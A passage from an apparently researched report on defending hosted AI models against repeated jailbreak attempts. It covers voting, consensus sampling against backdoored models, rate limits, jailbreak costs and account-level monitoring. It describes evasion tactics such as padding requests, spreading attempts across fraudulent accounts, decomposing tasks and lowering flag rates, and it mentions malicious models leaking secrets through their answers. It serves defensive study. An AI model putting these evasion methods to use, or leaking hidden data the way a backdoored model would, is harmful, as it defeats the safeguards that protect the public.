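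With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing cost nothing. With a high enough penalty, the best number of draws was zero. Models usually solved the easy tasks within a few draws, so raising the limit mainly added passing programs for hard tasks, and those programs were more likely to be faulty.

The same reasoning applies to safety, with harmful requests in place of hard tasks. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 carries the jailbreak from the earlier example, and every answer to the other requests is safe. If the checker's errors are independent and it flags three answers in a row, the probability that the request is a jailbreak is nearly 90%. After two flags, it is only about 16%. A service could reasonably redraw once or twice in case a flag is false, then refuse. The checker will still repeatedly flag answers to some harmless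 requests because it persistently misclassifies their topic.

Whether to release answers also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If 31% of the answers that pass are harmful, releasing them is worthwhile only if one harmful answer does less than about 2.2 times as much harm as a safe answer does good. Any sensible estimate for help with a weapon would be higher.

### What a vote can fix

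Voting avoids relying on a single extreme score, but it makes a jailbreak that usually works even more reliable. If each answer is independently harmful with probability 60%, a majority of 25 answers is harmful 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 is harmful 98% of the time. Voting helps against a jailbreak that usually fails. If the probability is 40%, the figures fall to 15% and 2%.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, describe the same limit for questions with correct answers. With more draws, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. They find this happens within a few dozen draws, after which extra answers cost money and can make a wrong result more certain.

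A vote can also look much more effective in a single-attempt test than it would be against a persistent attacker. Zhang and colleagues found this on two of three models with a vote over paraphrases. Voting on free-form answers is also difficult because, as Qiu and colleagues note, safety questions usually have no fixed answer on which several draws could agree. A service may have to vote on verdicts instead.

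Correlation limits how much a service learns from extra verdicts. If every pair has correlation ρ, the average of n verdicts is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a thousand verdicts are worth fewer than ten. Bay and Yearick use this formula to measure how accurately repeated sampling estimates a model's success rate, but it applies to any average of equally correlated yes-or-no results.

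*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that, with many candidates, taking a majority vote over more verdicts on each answer makes the accepted answers less reliable if it increases acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of correct ones. On mathematics problems, moving from one verdict to a majority of nine multiplied acceptance of wrong answers by 1.05 and of correct answers by 1.03, so the extra verdicts had almost no benefit. On science questions, they cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

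### Releasing only what several models would say

Some harms are practically impossible to find by inspecting an answer. A program can contain a deliberate security flaw among thousands of lines of code, and an image can encode a secret message without looking any different. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose comparing how likely several models were to produce the answer, without judging its content.

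The service runs k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones. It also sets a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round works as follows:

1. The service picks one of the k models at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models would have given exactly that answer.
3. It releases the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
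4. If it does not release the answer, it starts another round. After R rounds without a release, it abstains.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the models give an answer probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%, the service releases it with probability 2.5/3, or 83%. If the probabilities are 0.1%, 0.1% and 90%, the third model may produce the answer often, but the other two models' low probabilities mean the service releases it only about once in 300 times.

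The safety guarantee follows from a simple cancellation. In any round, the probability of drawing a particular answer is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the release probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the s lowest. For each unsafe answer, this cannot exceed the average over any chosen set of s models, including the safest s. Adding up all the unsafe answers shows that one round releases harm with at most the average risk of the safest s models. Over R rounds,

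risk ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models.

If two of the three models each have a one-in-a-million risk of giving a harmful answer and the third always gives one, the risk over ten rounds is at most 1 in 100,000. Picking a model at random would give a harmful answer a third of the time. The guarantee holds for any definition of an unsafe answer, including one nobody has thought of yet.

### The need for overlap

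The service can release an answer only if the models might plausibly have agreed on it. Let Z be the chance that a single round releases something, which is the average of the s lowest probabilities added up over all possible answers. The service abstains with probability

(1 − Z)^R.

Kalai and colleagues bound Z using the overlap between safe models. For each possible answer, they take the lowest probability that any safe model gives it, then add these values up. The overlap ranges from 0%, when the models have no possible answer in common, to 100%, when they are identical. When two of three models are safe and overlap by 20%, Z is at least 10%. In that case, raising the number of rounds from ten to 50 lowers the service's maximum abstention rate from 35% to 0.5%, but makes the risk bound five times as large.

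Lack of overlap is the main practical obstacle. Two safe models can give the same advice in different words, and the algorithm treats them as different answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that overlap may shrink exponentially as answers get longer. The method therefore looks more promising for yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and other short, restricted outputs than for ordinary chatbot replies. The service also needs each model's probability for the exact answer, which is hard to get from a competitor's hosted model.

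A small experiment with images illustrates consensus sampling under favourable conditions. Two sources drew ordinary images from the same model, and a third hid a made-up credit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none in 30 trials at each setting. It abstained in 37% of trials with one round and in none with four. The two ordinary sources overlapped completely, so the experiment is weak evidence about independently developed models. Thirty trials without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%.

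### Repeated calls, backdoors and jailbreaks

The bound applies to a single call. If the safest s models have an average risk ε, an attacker who makes N calls has at most about an NRε chance of succeeding at least once, as long as that product is small. With ε at one in a million and R = 10, that chance is at most 0.1% for 100 calls and about 10% for 10,000. With ε at one in a thousand, the limit for 100 calls rises to 63%.

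Leaked information also accumulates across answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that malicious models can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret through one answer. With R = 4 rounds, the limit is about 2.3 bits, so leaking the 67-bit number in the image experiment would take at least 29 answers. This limit would stop a casual leak but only slow down someone who can keep asking.

Kalai and colleagues think the method is better suited to defending against backdoors than jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model to make it misbehave. To defeat consensus sampling, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models, which is difficult if different organisations developed them. The models without the backdoor would respond safely to the trigger, so ε would stay small.

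A jailbreak needs no access to training, and some jailbreaks work on many models. If such a jailbreak makes even the safest models give harmful answers 20% of the time, the bound with ten rounds is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Agreement among the models may even make a harmful answer more likely to be released. Developing the models independently protects against tampering with one of them, but much less against a weakness they all learned from similar training.

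### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) proposes a variant called reliable consensus sampling that never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps every rejected answer. If no round releases an answer, it shortlists up to s rejected answers with the highest release probabilities. It scores each one by adding up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave that answer, then releases the answer with the highest score.

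If the fallback answer is unsafe with probability r, the risk bound becomes

R × average risk of the safest s models + (1 − Z)^R × r.

The added term is small only if the models overlap enough and the service runs enough rounds (R). *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the term as negligible when R is large, but its main guarantee assumes that R is no larger than the number of models. With five models, five rounds and Z = 10%, the service would use the fallback 59% of the time.

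The rule for choosing the fallback answer can also favour a malicious model. Suppose there are three models and two rounds, and two of the models are safe but have no overlap. The malicious model always gives the same harmful answer, so it assigns that answer a probability of 100%. Both rejected answers make the shortlist, and the harmful one has the largest total whenever the service has drawn it, which happens 56% of the time. The original algorithm would abstain in this example, and picking a model at random would release the harmful answer only a third of the time. The paper nevertheless reports that the variant was safer and more useful than the original in its experiments, at similar speed.

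## Rate limits and the price of an attempt

A service can also restrict how many attempts an attacker gets. Besides a rate limit, which covers a given period, it can set a total budget, which caps how many requests a customer may send altogether. A price per attempt sets a cap through the attacker's wallet. If the service allows r requests a day for t days and B requests in total, and the attacker has M dollars to spend at c dollars per attempt, then

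N ≤ the smallest of rt, B and M/c.

This covers all the attacker's requests together, so someone who wants answers to several harmful questions has fewer attempts for each.

A rate limit alone mainly slows the attacker down. A limit of ten requests a minute still allows 10,000 attempts in under 17 hours. To hold a customer to 100 attempts in a month, a service would have to limit them to about three requests a day, and hardly anyone would pay for that.

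### What a smaller budget buys

Suppose the chance that a single attempt succeeds varies across harmful requests according to the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution that Feng and colleagues used in their simulation. If a limit cuts the attacker from 10,000 attempts at each request to 100, the share of requests on which every attempt fails rises from about 4% to about 26%.

A hundredfold cut in attempts has so little effect because the 9,900 lost attempts would mostly have gone to hard requests. By the growth law derived earlier, the cut multiplies the share of requests that hold by about 100^α, which is 6.3 when α is 0.4 and would be 2.5 if α were 0.2.

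Cutting the number of attempts reduces an attacker's success more when requests are similar in difficulty. If each attempt had a 0.05% chance of success on every request, the attacker would fail on 0.7% of requests with 10,000 attempts at each, and on 95% with 100. The cut also has a proportionally larger effect when the safeguards are already strong. If the chance per attempt were 0.001%, the same cut would lower the attacker's chance of success on a request from 9.5% to 0.1%, almost in proportion to the number of attempts.

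Long tasks are the other case where rate limits work well. Suppose an attacker needs answers to eight questions, and the chance of success per attempt varies independently between questions, following a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution. Cutting the attempts at each question from 10,000 to 100 lowers the chance of getting all eight answers from 71% to 9%. If the 100 attempts have to cover all eight questions, splitting them evenly gives a chance of about 0.1%. Moving unused attempts from easy questions to hard ones would help, but the chance would still be below 9%.

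### Limits that tighten after a flag

A service can restrict only the customers whose requests raise flags. If each failed attempt raises a flag with probability d and the service cuts the customer off after k flags, the attacker gets k/d failed attempts on average. With k = 3 and d = 50%, the attacker averages six attempts, and roughly two-thirds of the Beta(0.4, 4) requests would hold. If the attacker finds a style of attack that raises a flag only 1% of the time, the average rises to 300 attempts and only about 17% would hold.

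Services differ considerably in how often they flag failed attempts. Timm and colleagues sent 360 harmful requests to four models, ten times each, with no jailbreak. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every one before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked most of the biology requests but fewer than 3% of the chemistry requests, and the model itself refused the remaining chemistry requests. A limit triggered only by blocked requests would hardly slow someone who asks GPT-5.6 Sol about chemical weapons, so the service would have to count the model's refusals too.

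The same test shows that plain repetition now achieves little, at least over ten tries. Of the 360 requests, it got a harmful answer to none on Fable 5, one each on GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 15 on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The drawback of the three-flag rule is that mistaken flags can cut off harmless customers. Anthropic's newer gates flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a customer who sends 10,000 harmless requests a month would get five flags on average. If the flags fall at random, the rule would cut off about seven in eight such customers. A service can avoid this by letting old flags expire or by looking at the share of requests flagged instead of the count, but both changes also let a patient attacker make more attempts.

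### What an attempt costs

Money has not been much of a limit for most attackers. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o at $9, in an attack that succeeded on half the requests. An attempt cost about a tenth of a cent if the $9 covers all 159 requests, as the wording suggests, or nine cents if it covers only one. At those rates, ten thousand attempts at one request would cost between about $10 and $900. These are 2024 prices for short text requests.

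Attempts on today's models can cost more, because the models often reason at length before answering. But an attacker who finds a reusable jailbreak pays for the search only once. After that, most requests need only an attempt or two, so neither the price of an attempt nor a cap on attempts per request makes much difference. The cost of finding such a jailbreak is therefore more useful to know than the price of an attempt.

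### Pricing a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates that cost for four frontier models. Timm and colleagues sorted known jailbreaks into more than 60 basic techniques and combined them into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500. A combination that passed the 75% threshold described earlier counted as a reliable, or "universal", jailbreak.

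They then modelled an attacker who tries combinations in random order and wants just one that works:

1. The attacker tests a combination on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half.
2. The attacker tests each survivor on about 100 requests and stops at the first one that clears the 75% bar.

Telling a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time takes 103 requests by the usual statistical standards, with 8 in the first step and 95 more in the second. If a tenth of the combinations survive the first step, the average combination takes 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5, attempts. The total cost is this average multiplied by the price of an attempt and the expected number of combinations. In the model, the cost is also higher when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because an attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

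| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | none found | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

No combination was reliable in any area on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate is "more than $14,200" for these two models, and for the other two in biology.

The better-known figures are lower. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, compared with $206 in the table. The $24 is the total spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found, many of them similar, so an attacker can't count on finding a first jailbreak for that amount. According to the announcement, $58 was also enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every area tested, but the full report lists no reliable jailbreak of Grok in biology.

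The $14,200 is a lower bound that depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tried. None of the 1,500 worked, which by the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1 in 500 combinations of this kind would. The $14,200 is what it would cost to find a working combination at that rate. If FAR.AI had tried 15,000 without success, the figure for the same model would have been about ten times as high. So the leaderboard shows convincingly that two of the models are much harder to break than the other two, but not how hard they are or which of them is harder. On modelled costs alone, the two stronger models were at least 69 to 139 times as expensive to break as Grok in the four areas where Grok broke.

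The cost of an attack depends as much on the attacker's method as on the provider's prices. Without the eight-request screen, the median cost rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. All of these costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so a beginner would pay more.

A skilled attacker might pay less. Timm and colleagues tested only attacks fixed in advance, not adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's replies. They note that adaptive attacks can work especially well on the best-defended models, and that these attacks are too expensive for a large survey but not for a handful of requests. A real attacker may have only a few requests and so be able to afford them.

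FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. It lists known attacks that a frontier model should withstand, chosen because some developer already has a working defence against each. A model that fails is open to attacks that its competitors can stop, though passing does not show that a model is safe. The accompanying advice covers filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals, and training the model to resist instructions to switch off its safeguards. These measures all lower p but do not limit N, so a provider could follow the advice in full and still let an attacker keep trying all day.

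FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as major models come out. For models released since July, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives break rates per attempt instead of costs. In November 2026, jailbreak attacks seeking help with biological weapons broke OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 2.9% of attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 6.2%. If attempts are independent, a service would have to stop an attacker after three attempts on Astra and one on Neon to keep the chance of a break below 10%. Because requests differ in difficulty, the real chance grows more slowly with repeated attempts, but a limit that is workable for ordinary use would still allow attackers far too many.

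Skill matters as well as the number of attempts. In Gray Swan's public attack competitions, which covered 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each. Only 1,179 of the participants ever broke a model.

### Many accounts and several providers

A limit per account restricts an attacker only if new accounts are hard to get. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. An attacker with that many accounts could also get around a limit on jailbreak attempts. The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, so even a lifetime cap of 1,000 would not have affected a typical one.

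Much of this access came through resellers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so commercial proxy services resell access through networks of accounts on Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. A cap of 100 attempts per account would still allow two million attempts across 20,000 accounts. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, an attacker who made two million attempts at each request would fail on only about 0.5% of requests.

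Identity checks work by making accounts expensive. If an account costs the attacker a dollars and allows k attempts before it is blocked or used up, each attempt really costs

c + a/k.

If c, the cost of an attempt excluding the account, is a tenth of a cent and a $50 account lasts for 10,000 attempts, each attempt costs 0.6 cents in total and $1,000 buys about 167,000. If the account lasts for only 100 attempts, each costs about 50 cents and $1,000 buys about 2,000. Identity checks and tight limits each do little alone, because an attacker can spread the price of an account over many attempts or keep opening free accounts. This is a good argument for combining identity checks with limits that tighten after an account is flagged, since ordinary customers would rarely reach those limits.

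Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. It also looks for coordinated activity across accounts. Stolen credentials bypass the verification checks because the account belongs to a real customer who has already passed them. That customer is billed for the attacker's attempts, and any resulting flags go on the customer's account.

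A stricter method is to approve customers before giving them any access. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so that others could assess what it could do. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking ability. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, so the restriction allowed time for testing but did not limit attempts permanently.

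None of this stops an attacker from going to another company. Each provider sets its own limits, and the attacker's cost is the lowest among all models capable enough for the task. For chemical weapons, that was $102 among the four models in July, regardless of what Anthropic and OpenAI had spent on safeguards. The attacker can also search for a jailbreak on a weakly defended service and then try it on a better-defended one, using few attempts there. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised success across models and areas, while others helped only in some of them, but nothing that worked on Grok or Gemini was reliable on the two better-defended models.

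### Weights that anyone can download

No rate limit applies once a developer has released a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run as many attempts as they can afford, without the developer flagging their requests or closing their account. Rented computing still costs money, but the providers don't check the requests.

Retrying is often unnecessary. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a single fixed attack text worked across many requests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open model. A company can patch a hosted model when such a text becomes public, but it can't patch copies people have already downloaded, so the attack keeps working on those copies indefinitely.

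Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute eventually broke every system it tested, though some were much harder to break than others. Open models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Experts needed about five hours to break safeguards on biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

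Limits on hosted models mainly protect capabilities that the best open models lack, as FAR.AI's own method shows. To decide what a harmful answer should contain, Timm and colleagues collected ten answers to every test request from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They describe expert review of the requests but not of the answers, some of which may be wrong. Even so, an attacker satisfied with answers of that quality has no reason to pay for thousands of attempts on a hosted service.

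### Heavy users and outside testers

General limits hurt legitimate heavy users the most. A business that sends thousands of documents through a model each day looks much like an attacker if the service only counts requests. Commercial pressure also pushes providers to raise limits. Anthropic has raised Claude's usage limits and announced a deal with SpaceX for more computing power, which suggests that its general limits depend at least partly on capacity.

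Limits that tighten after a flag don't affect most of these customers, but they do restrict safety testers, whose requests are harmful by design. Testers also need more attempts than attackers, because an attacker can stop at the first success while a tester has to measure how often attacks succeed. Running all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. Timm and colleagues found this too expensive, and even their first screening stage took 60,000 attempts per model. Even a cap high enough to give an attacker a fair chance of success would have made the study impossible.

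Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model before release instead of weeks, and that larger tests are becoming too expensive to run (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers who find a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to report it to companies, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

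Outside testers have some authorised ways to attack models. Companies give selected partners early access and run research programmes, and Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes in competitions where people attack models with permission. Providers could also give verified testers higher limits and ignore flags on their accounts, but these accounts would be the most valuable kind for an attacker to obtain, and fraudsters have already exploited security research programmes. Providers therefore have to check these applicants more strictly than ordinary customers, which is hardest on small teams and independent researchers.

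## Monitoring users across many attempts

Flags raised by an attacker's failed attempts are evidence about the attacker's account. A gate that checks each interaction separately discards that evidence, so the hundredth attempt gets the same scrutiny as a new customer's first request. Account-level monitoring records the flags and evaluates them together.

### How quickly flags add up

Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and a safeguard flags 95% of attackers' requests and 0.1% of everyone else's. Before any flag, the odds that a given user is an attacker are 1 to 99,999. A flag is 950 times as likely on an attacker's request as on a harmless user's (95% divided by 0.1%), so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by 950, to about 1 to 105. A second flag in a row raises the odds to about 9 to 1, and a third raises them to more than 8,000 to 1.

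Counting users gives the same answer. If 100,000 users send one request each, the safeguard flags about 100 harmless users along with the attacker. If they send two each, the safeguard probably flags the attacker twice, but it flags only one in a million harmless users twice.

For a user with k flags in m requests, the odds are

prior odds × (d/f)^k × ((1 − d)/(1 − f))^(m − k),

where d is the share of an attacker's requests that raise a flag and f is the share for everyone else. In the example, each request without a flag divides the odds by about 20. A harmless customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 26% chance of collecting at least two flags, but the 998 or so other requests show that this customer is not behaving like the attacker in the example.

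A service that acted on two flags in a row would usually stop this attacker after two or three attempts. At a 1% success rate per attempt, the attacker would have roughly a 2% chance of succeeding, compared with 63% over 100 attempts.

### Researchers, padding and spare accounts

The calculation assumes that all harmless users raise flags at the same low rate, but biology and security researchers raise them more often. If the 100,000 users include 100 researchers whose requests raise flags 20% of the time, about four of them will get two flags in two requests. The odds that a user with two flags is the attacker then fall from 9 to 1 in favor to about 4.5 to 1 against.

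Longer records help distinguish attackers from researchers if researchers are flagged less often. In ten requests, an attacker would typically get nine or ten flags and a researcher two. Longer records don't help if the classifier flags everything on a researcher's topic. Repeated flags on the same text also add little if the classifier always gives the same text the same verdict.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research. The company runs a reviewed access programme for such work, and each approval covers only a particular person or service, project and model. A service that knows which users do this work can judge their flags against a more realistic rate of false flags.

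Attackers can also pad their attempts with harmless requests. The table applies the earlier figures to a monitor that keeps the full record and is given the expected amount of padding.

| Harmful share of the attacker's requests | Harmful attempts before the odds reach 9 to 1 | Total requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 2 | about 2 |
| 1% | about 9 | about 900 |
| 0.1% | about 39 | about 39,000 |

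Padding takes a lot of effort and gives the attacker only a few more attempts. An attack that rarely raises flags is much more useful. If only 1% of harmful attempts raised a flag, the attacker could make about 1,000 attempts without padding before the odds reached 9 to 1.

Spreading attempts over many accounts is the most serious problem for the defender. If an attacker uses each account only once, no account gets more than one flag, so the odds for each account stay near 1 to 105 however many attempts the attacker makes. The service then has to find the connection between the accounts.

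### Earlier work on related queries

Researchers first studied this kind of monitoring on image classifiers. An attacker trying to fool a classifier usually sends a long series of nearly identical images to see which changes affect the result. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for such series instead of judging each image on its own. Its detector, a neural network trained to recognise similar queries, easily caught the best attacks of the time. The paper also introduced "query blinding", a general strategy for attacking such detectors.

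Similarity between queries is an imperfect sign of an attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of similarity-based detectors can catch at a given false-alarm rate. Before that, designers had mostly chosen their similarity thresholds by trial and error. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera, which can cause false alarms because they resemble one another as closely as an attacker's queries do. It also describes a method that flags accounts with many queries close to the classifier's decision boundary. An attacker who can produce such queries is probably close to success already, so this method may detect the attack too late.

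*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) argues that researchers should count an attack's flagged queries separately from its total, because a flag can lead to throttling or suspension. Its redesigned versions of existing attacks raise between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flags, though some need far more queries overall. Even the largest reduction may not be enough against a strict monitor, since an attack that used to raise 1,000 flags would still raise about 137.

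### Deployed classifiers and the case for account-level monitoring

Classifiers now in service are accurate enough that a few flags are strong evidence that a user is an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured their system's 0.05% refusal rate on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a trial that ran alongside the live service. The system increased compute by 3.5%. If such a classifier caught 95% of an attacker's requests, two flags in two requests would raise the odds that the user in the earlier example is an attacker to about 36 to 1.

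A classifier that judges each interaction alone does not use evidence from a user's other attempts. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) reported that an automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute had defeated classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack took 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Anthropic's classifier, and took 800,000 queries and cost $210 against OpenAI's. It raised many flags, but the accounts used were exempt from bans. Davies and colleagues conclude that single-interaction defences need to be supplemented with account-level monitoring.

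The exemption greatly affects the cost of the attack. If a tenth of the queries raised flags and the service banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would lose 660 accounts over 660,000 queries. At the earlier illustrative price of $50 an account, the bans would add about $33,000 to the cost.

### Keeping a record for each user

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested monitors against attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. This is harder to detect than retrying, because a service may have no reason to refuse any single question. The paper measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful example above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. A standard classifier scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on the split-up questions. Training on examples of the same attacks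 raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

They then judged each user by their whole history. A monitor that read only a user's most recent queries worked until the attacker sent enough harmless ones to push the harmful ones out of view. They therefore kept each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30, however old they were. A larger model read this collection and decided whether the user was harmful. Among simulated users with between 10 and 400 queries, this raised the larger model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. The AUC of a smaller specialised classifier rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

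Padding still caused many more false alarms, even with the better monitor. The method also assumes that the service can trace all of a person's queries to one user.

### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a newer monitor that does not make that assumption. It gives every request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Most requests never reach this step, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

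They split cyberattacks among many accounts, hid them in simulated traffic, and compared the monitor with one that judged each conversation alone. Recall here is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
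| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a more sensitive setting, the monitor also cut the time to detection from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. It refused 4.30% of harmless conversations at that setting, whereas the standard monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many attacks.

These are improvements over a weak baseline, but the false alarms are far too frequent for a large service. Even a 1.47% false alarm rate would mean refusing 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Attacks in real traffic are also probably much rarer than one conversation in 100, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The monitor would be more useful for choosing cases to check more closely than for refusing requests.

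In a two-month test, six people made more than 100,000 attacks on the monitor under 1,159 user IDs. They could see its scores and groupings. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same attack even when they changed IDs. It became more likely to flag a harmful request as related activity built up in other sessions. Additional activity within a single conversation did not have the same effect beyond the first few thousand tokens.

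A best-of-N attacker makes many variations of one request, which is the pattern this monitor is designed to detect. But the testers found that changing vocabulary could split an attack between groups and delay the review. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

### When nothing connects the accounts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, are much more pessimistic. They consider an attacker who splits a task into permissible requests, sends them through accounts that the service cannot link, and combines the answers elsewhere. Unrelated customers could send the same requests. The service's records would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of them could distinguish the attacker from the customers.

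The defender can still do well if ordinary users are recognisable. When harmless requests for the same kinds of help came from familiar accounts, blocking unfamiliar accounts stopped all single-attempt attacks and refused about 0.8% of the harmless requests. When harmless users also arrived through new accounts, the same protection required refusing 17.5% of their requests.

Retries remove most of this advantage. Let D be the share of matching harmless requests that the service must refuse to stop every single-attempt attack, and β the share it is willing to refuse. If the attacker can try each step R times, the lowest possible chance of a successful attack is

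1 − β / (D × [R − (R − 1)β]),

or zero if this is negative. To keep blocking the attacker's retries, the service must also keep blocking harmless users who retry, so the same budget of refusals buys less protection. With D = 0.8% and β = 1%, the attacker's chance is zero with one attempt, 37% with two and 92% with 16.

Sun and colleagues also tested practical monitors on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. They allowed each monitor to refuse at most 1% of the harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On new task families, every method that stayed within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. An adaptation of the 2026 grouping monitor blocked nothing at that setting.

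The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The grouping monitor's gains came with more false alarms than Sun and colleagues allow, and the harmless users in their study ask for exactly the same help as the attacker. Their tasks are synthetic, and they don't claim to know how often real traffic looks like this. A best-of-N attacker is also easier to catch than theirs, because each attempt asks for something harmful and can raise a flag on its own. But their main conclusion probably holds for retries too: a monitor needs reliable links between accounts, or the service must make new accounts and retries costly.

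### Linking accounts in practice

Services can monitor more than the text of requests. Anthropic traced the three model-copying campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, though the campaign eventually produced more than 13 million exchanges. An attacker who needs a few hundred attempts would leave much less evidence.

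Linking requests on weak evidence can also lead a service to accuse the wrong people. Thousands of people at a university may share one IP address. If 1,000 of them send ten harmless requests each, a 0.1% false-flag rate produces about ten flags. A service that treated them as one user and looked only at the number of flags would mistake them for a persistent attacker.

Many people reach a model through another company's app, so the model's provider sees only that company's account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends that such companies scramble each person's email address or user ID into a stable identifier and attach it to that person's requests. OpenAI can then block one person instead of the whole company. The identifiers are optional, and OpenAI asks the companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since it cannot easily do this itself.

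### Matching the response to the evidence

A service can act before it has proof by matching its response to the odds that a user is an attacker. At odds of 1 to 105, a ban would hit about 105 harmless users for every attacker, but a short delay for further checks would inconvenience those users only slightly. At 9 to 1, suspending the account while somebody reviews it is easier to justify.

OpenAI's documented responses roughly follow this pattern. If the company suspects a user of breaking its rules, it may hold back an answer until additional checks have passed. If a business customer repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. It cuts off access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. This gives an honest business time to find the user responsible, but an automated attack sending ten requests a minute could make about 100,000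 attempts in a week. The gates can still block those attempts individually.

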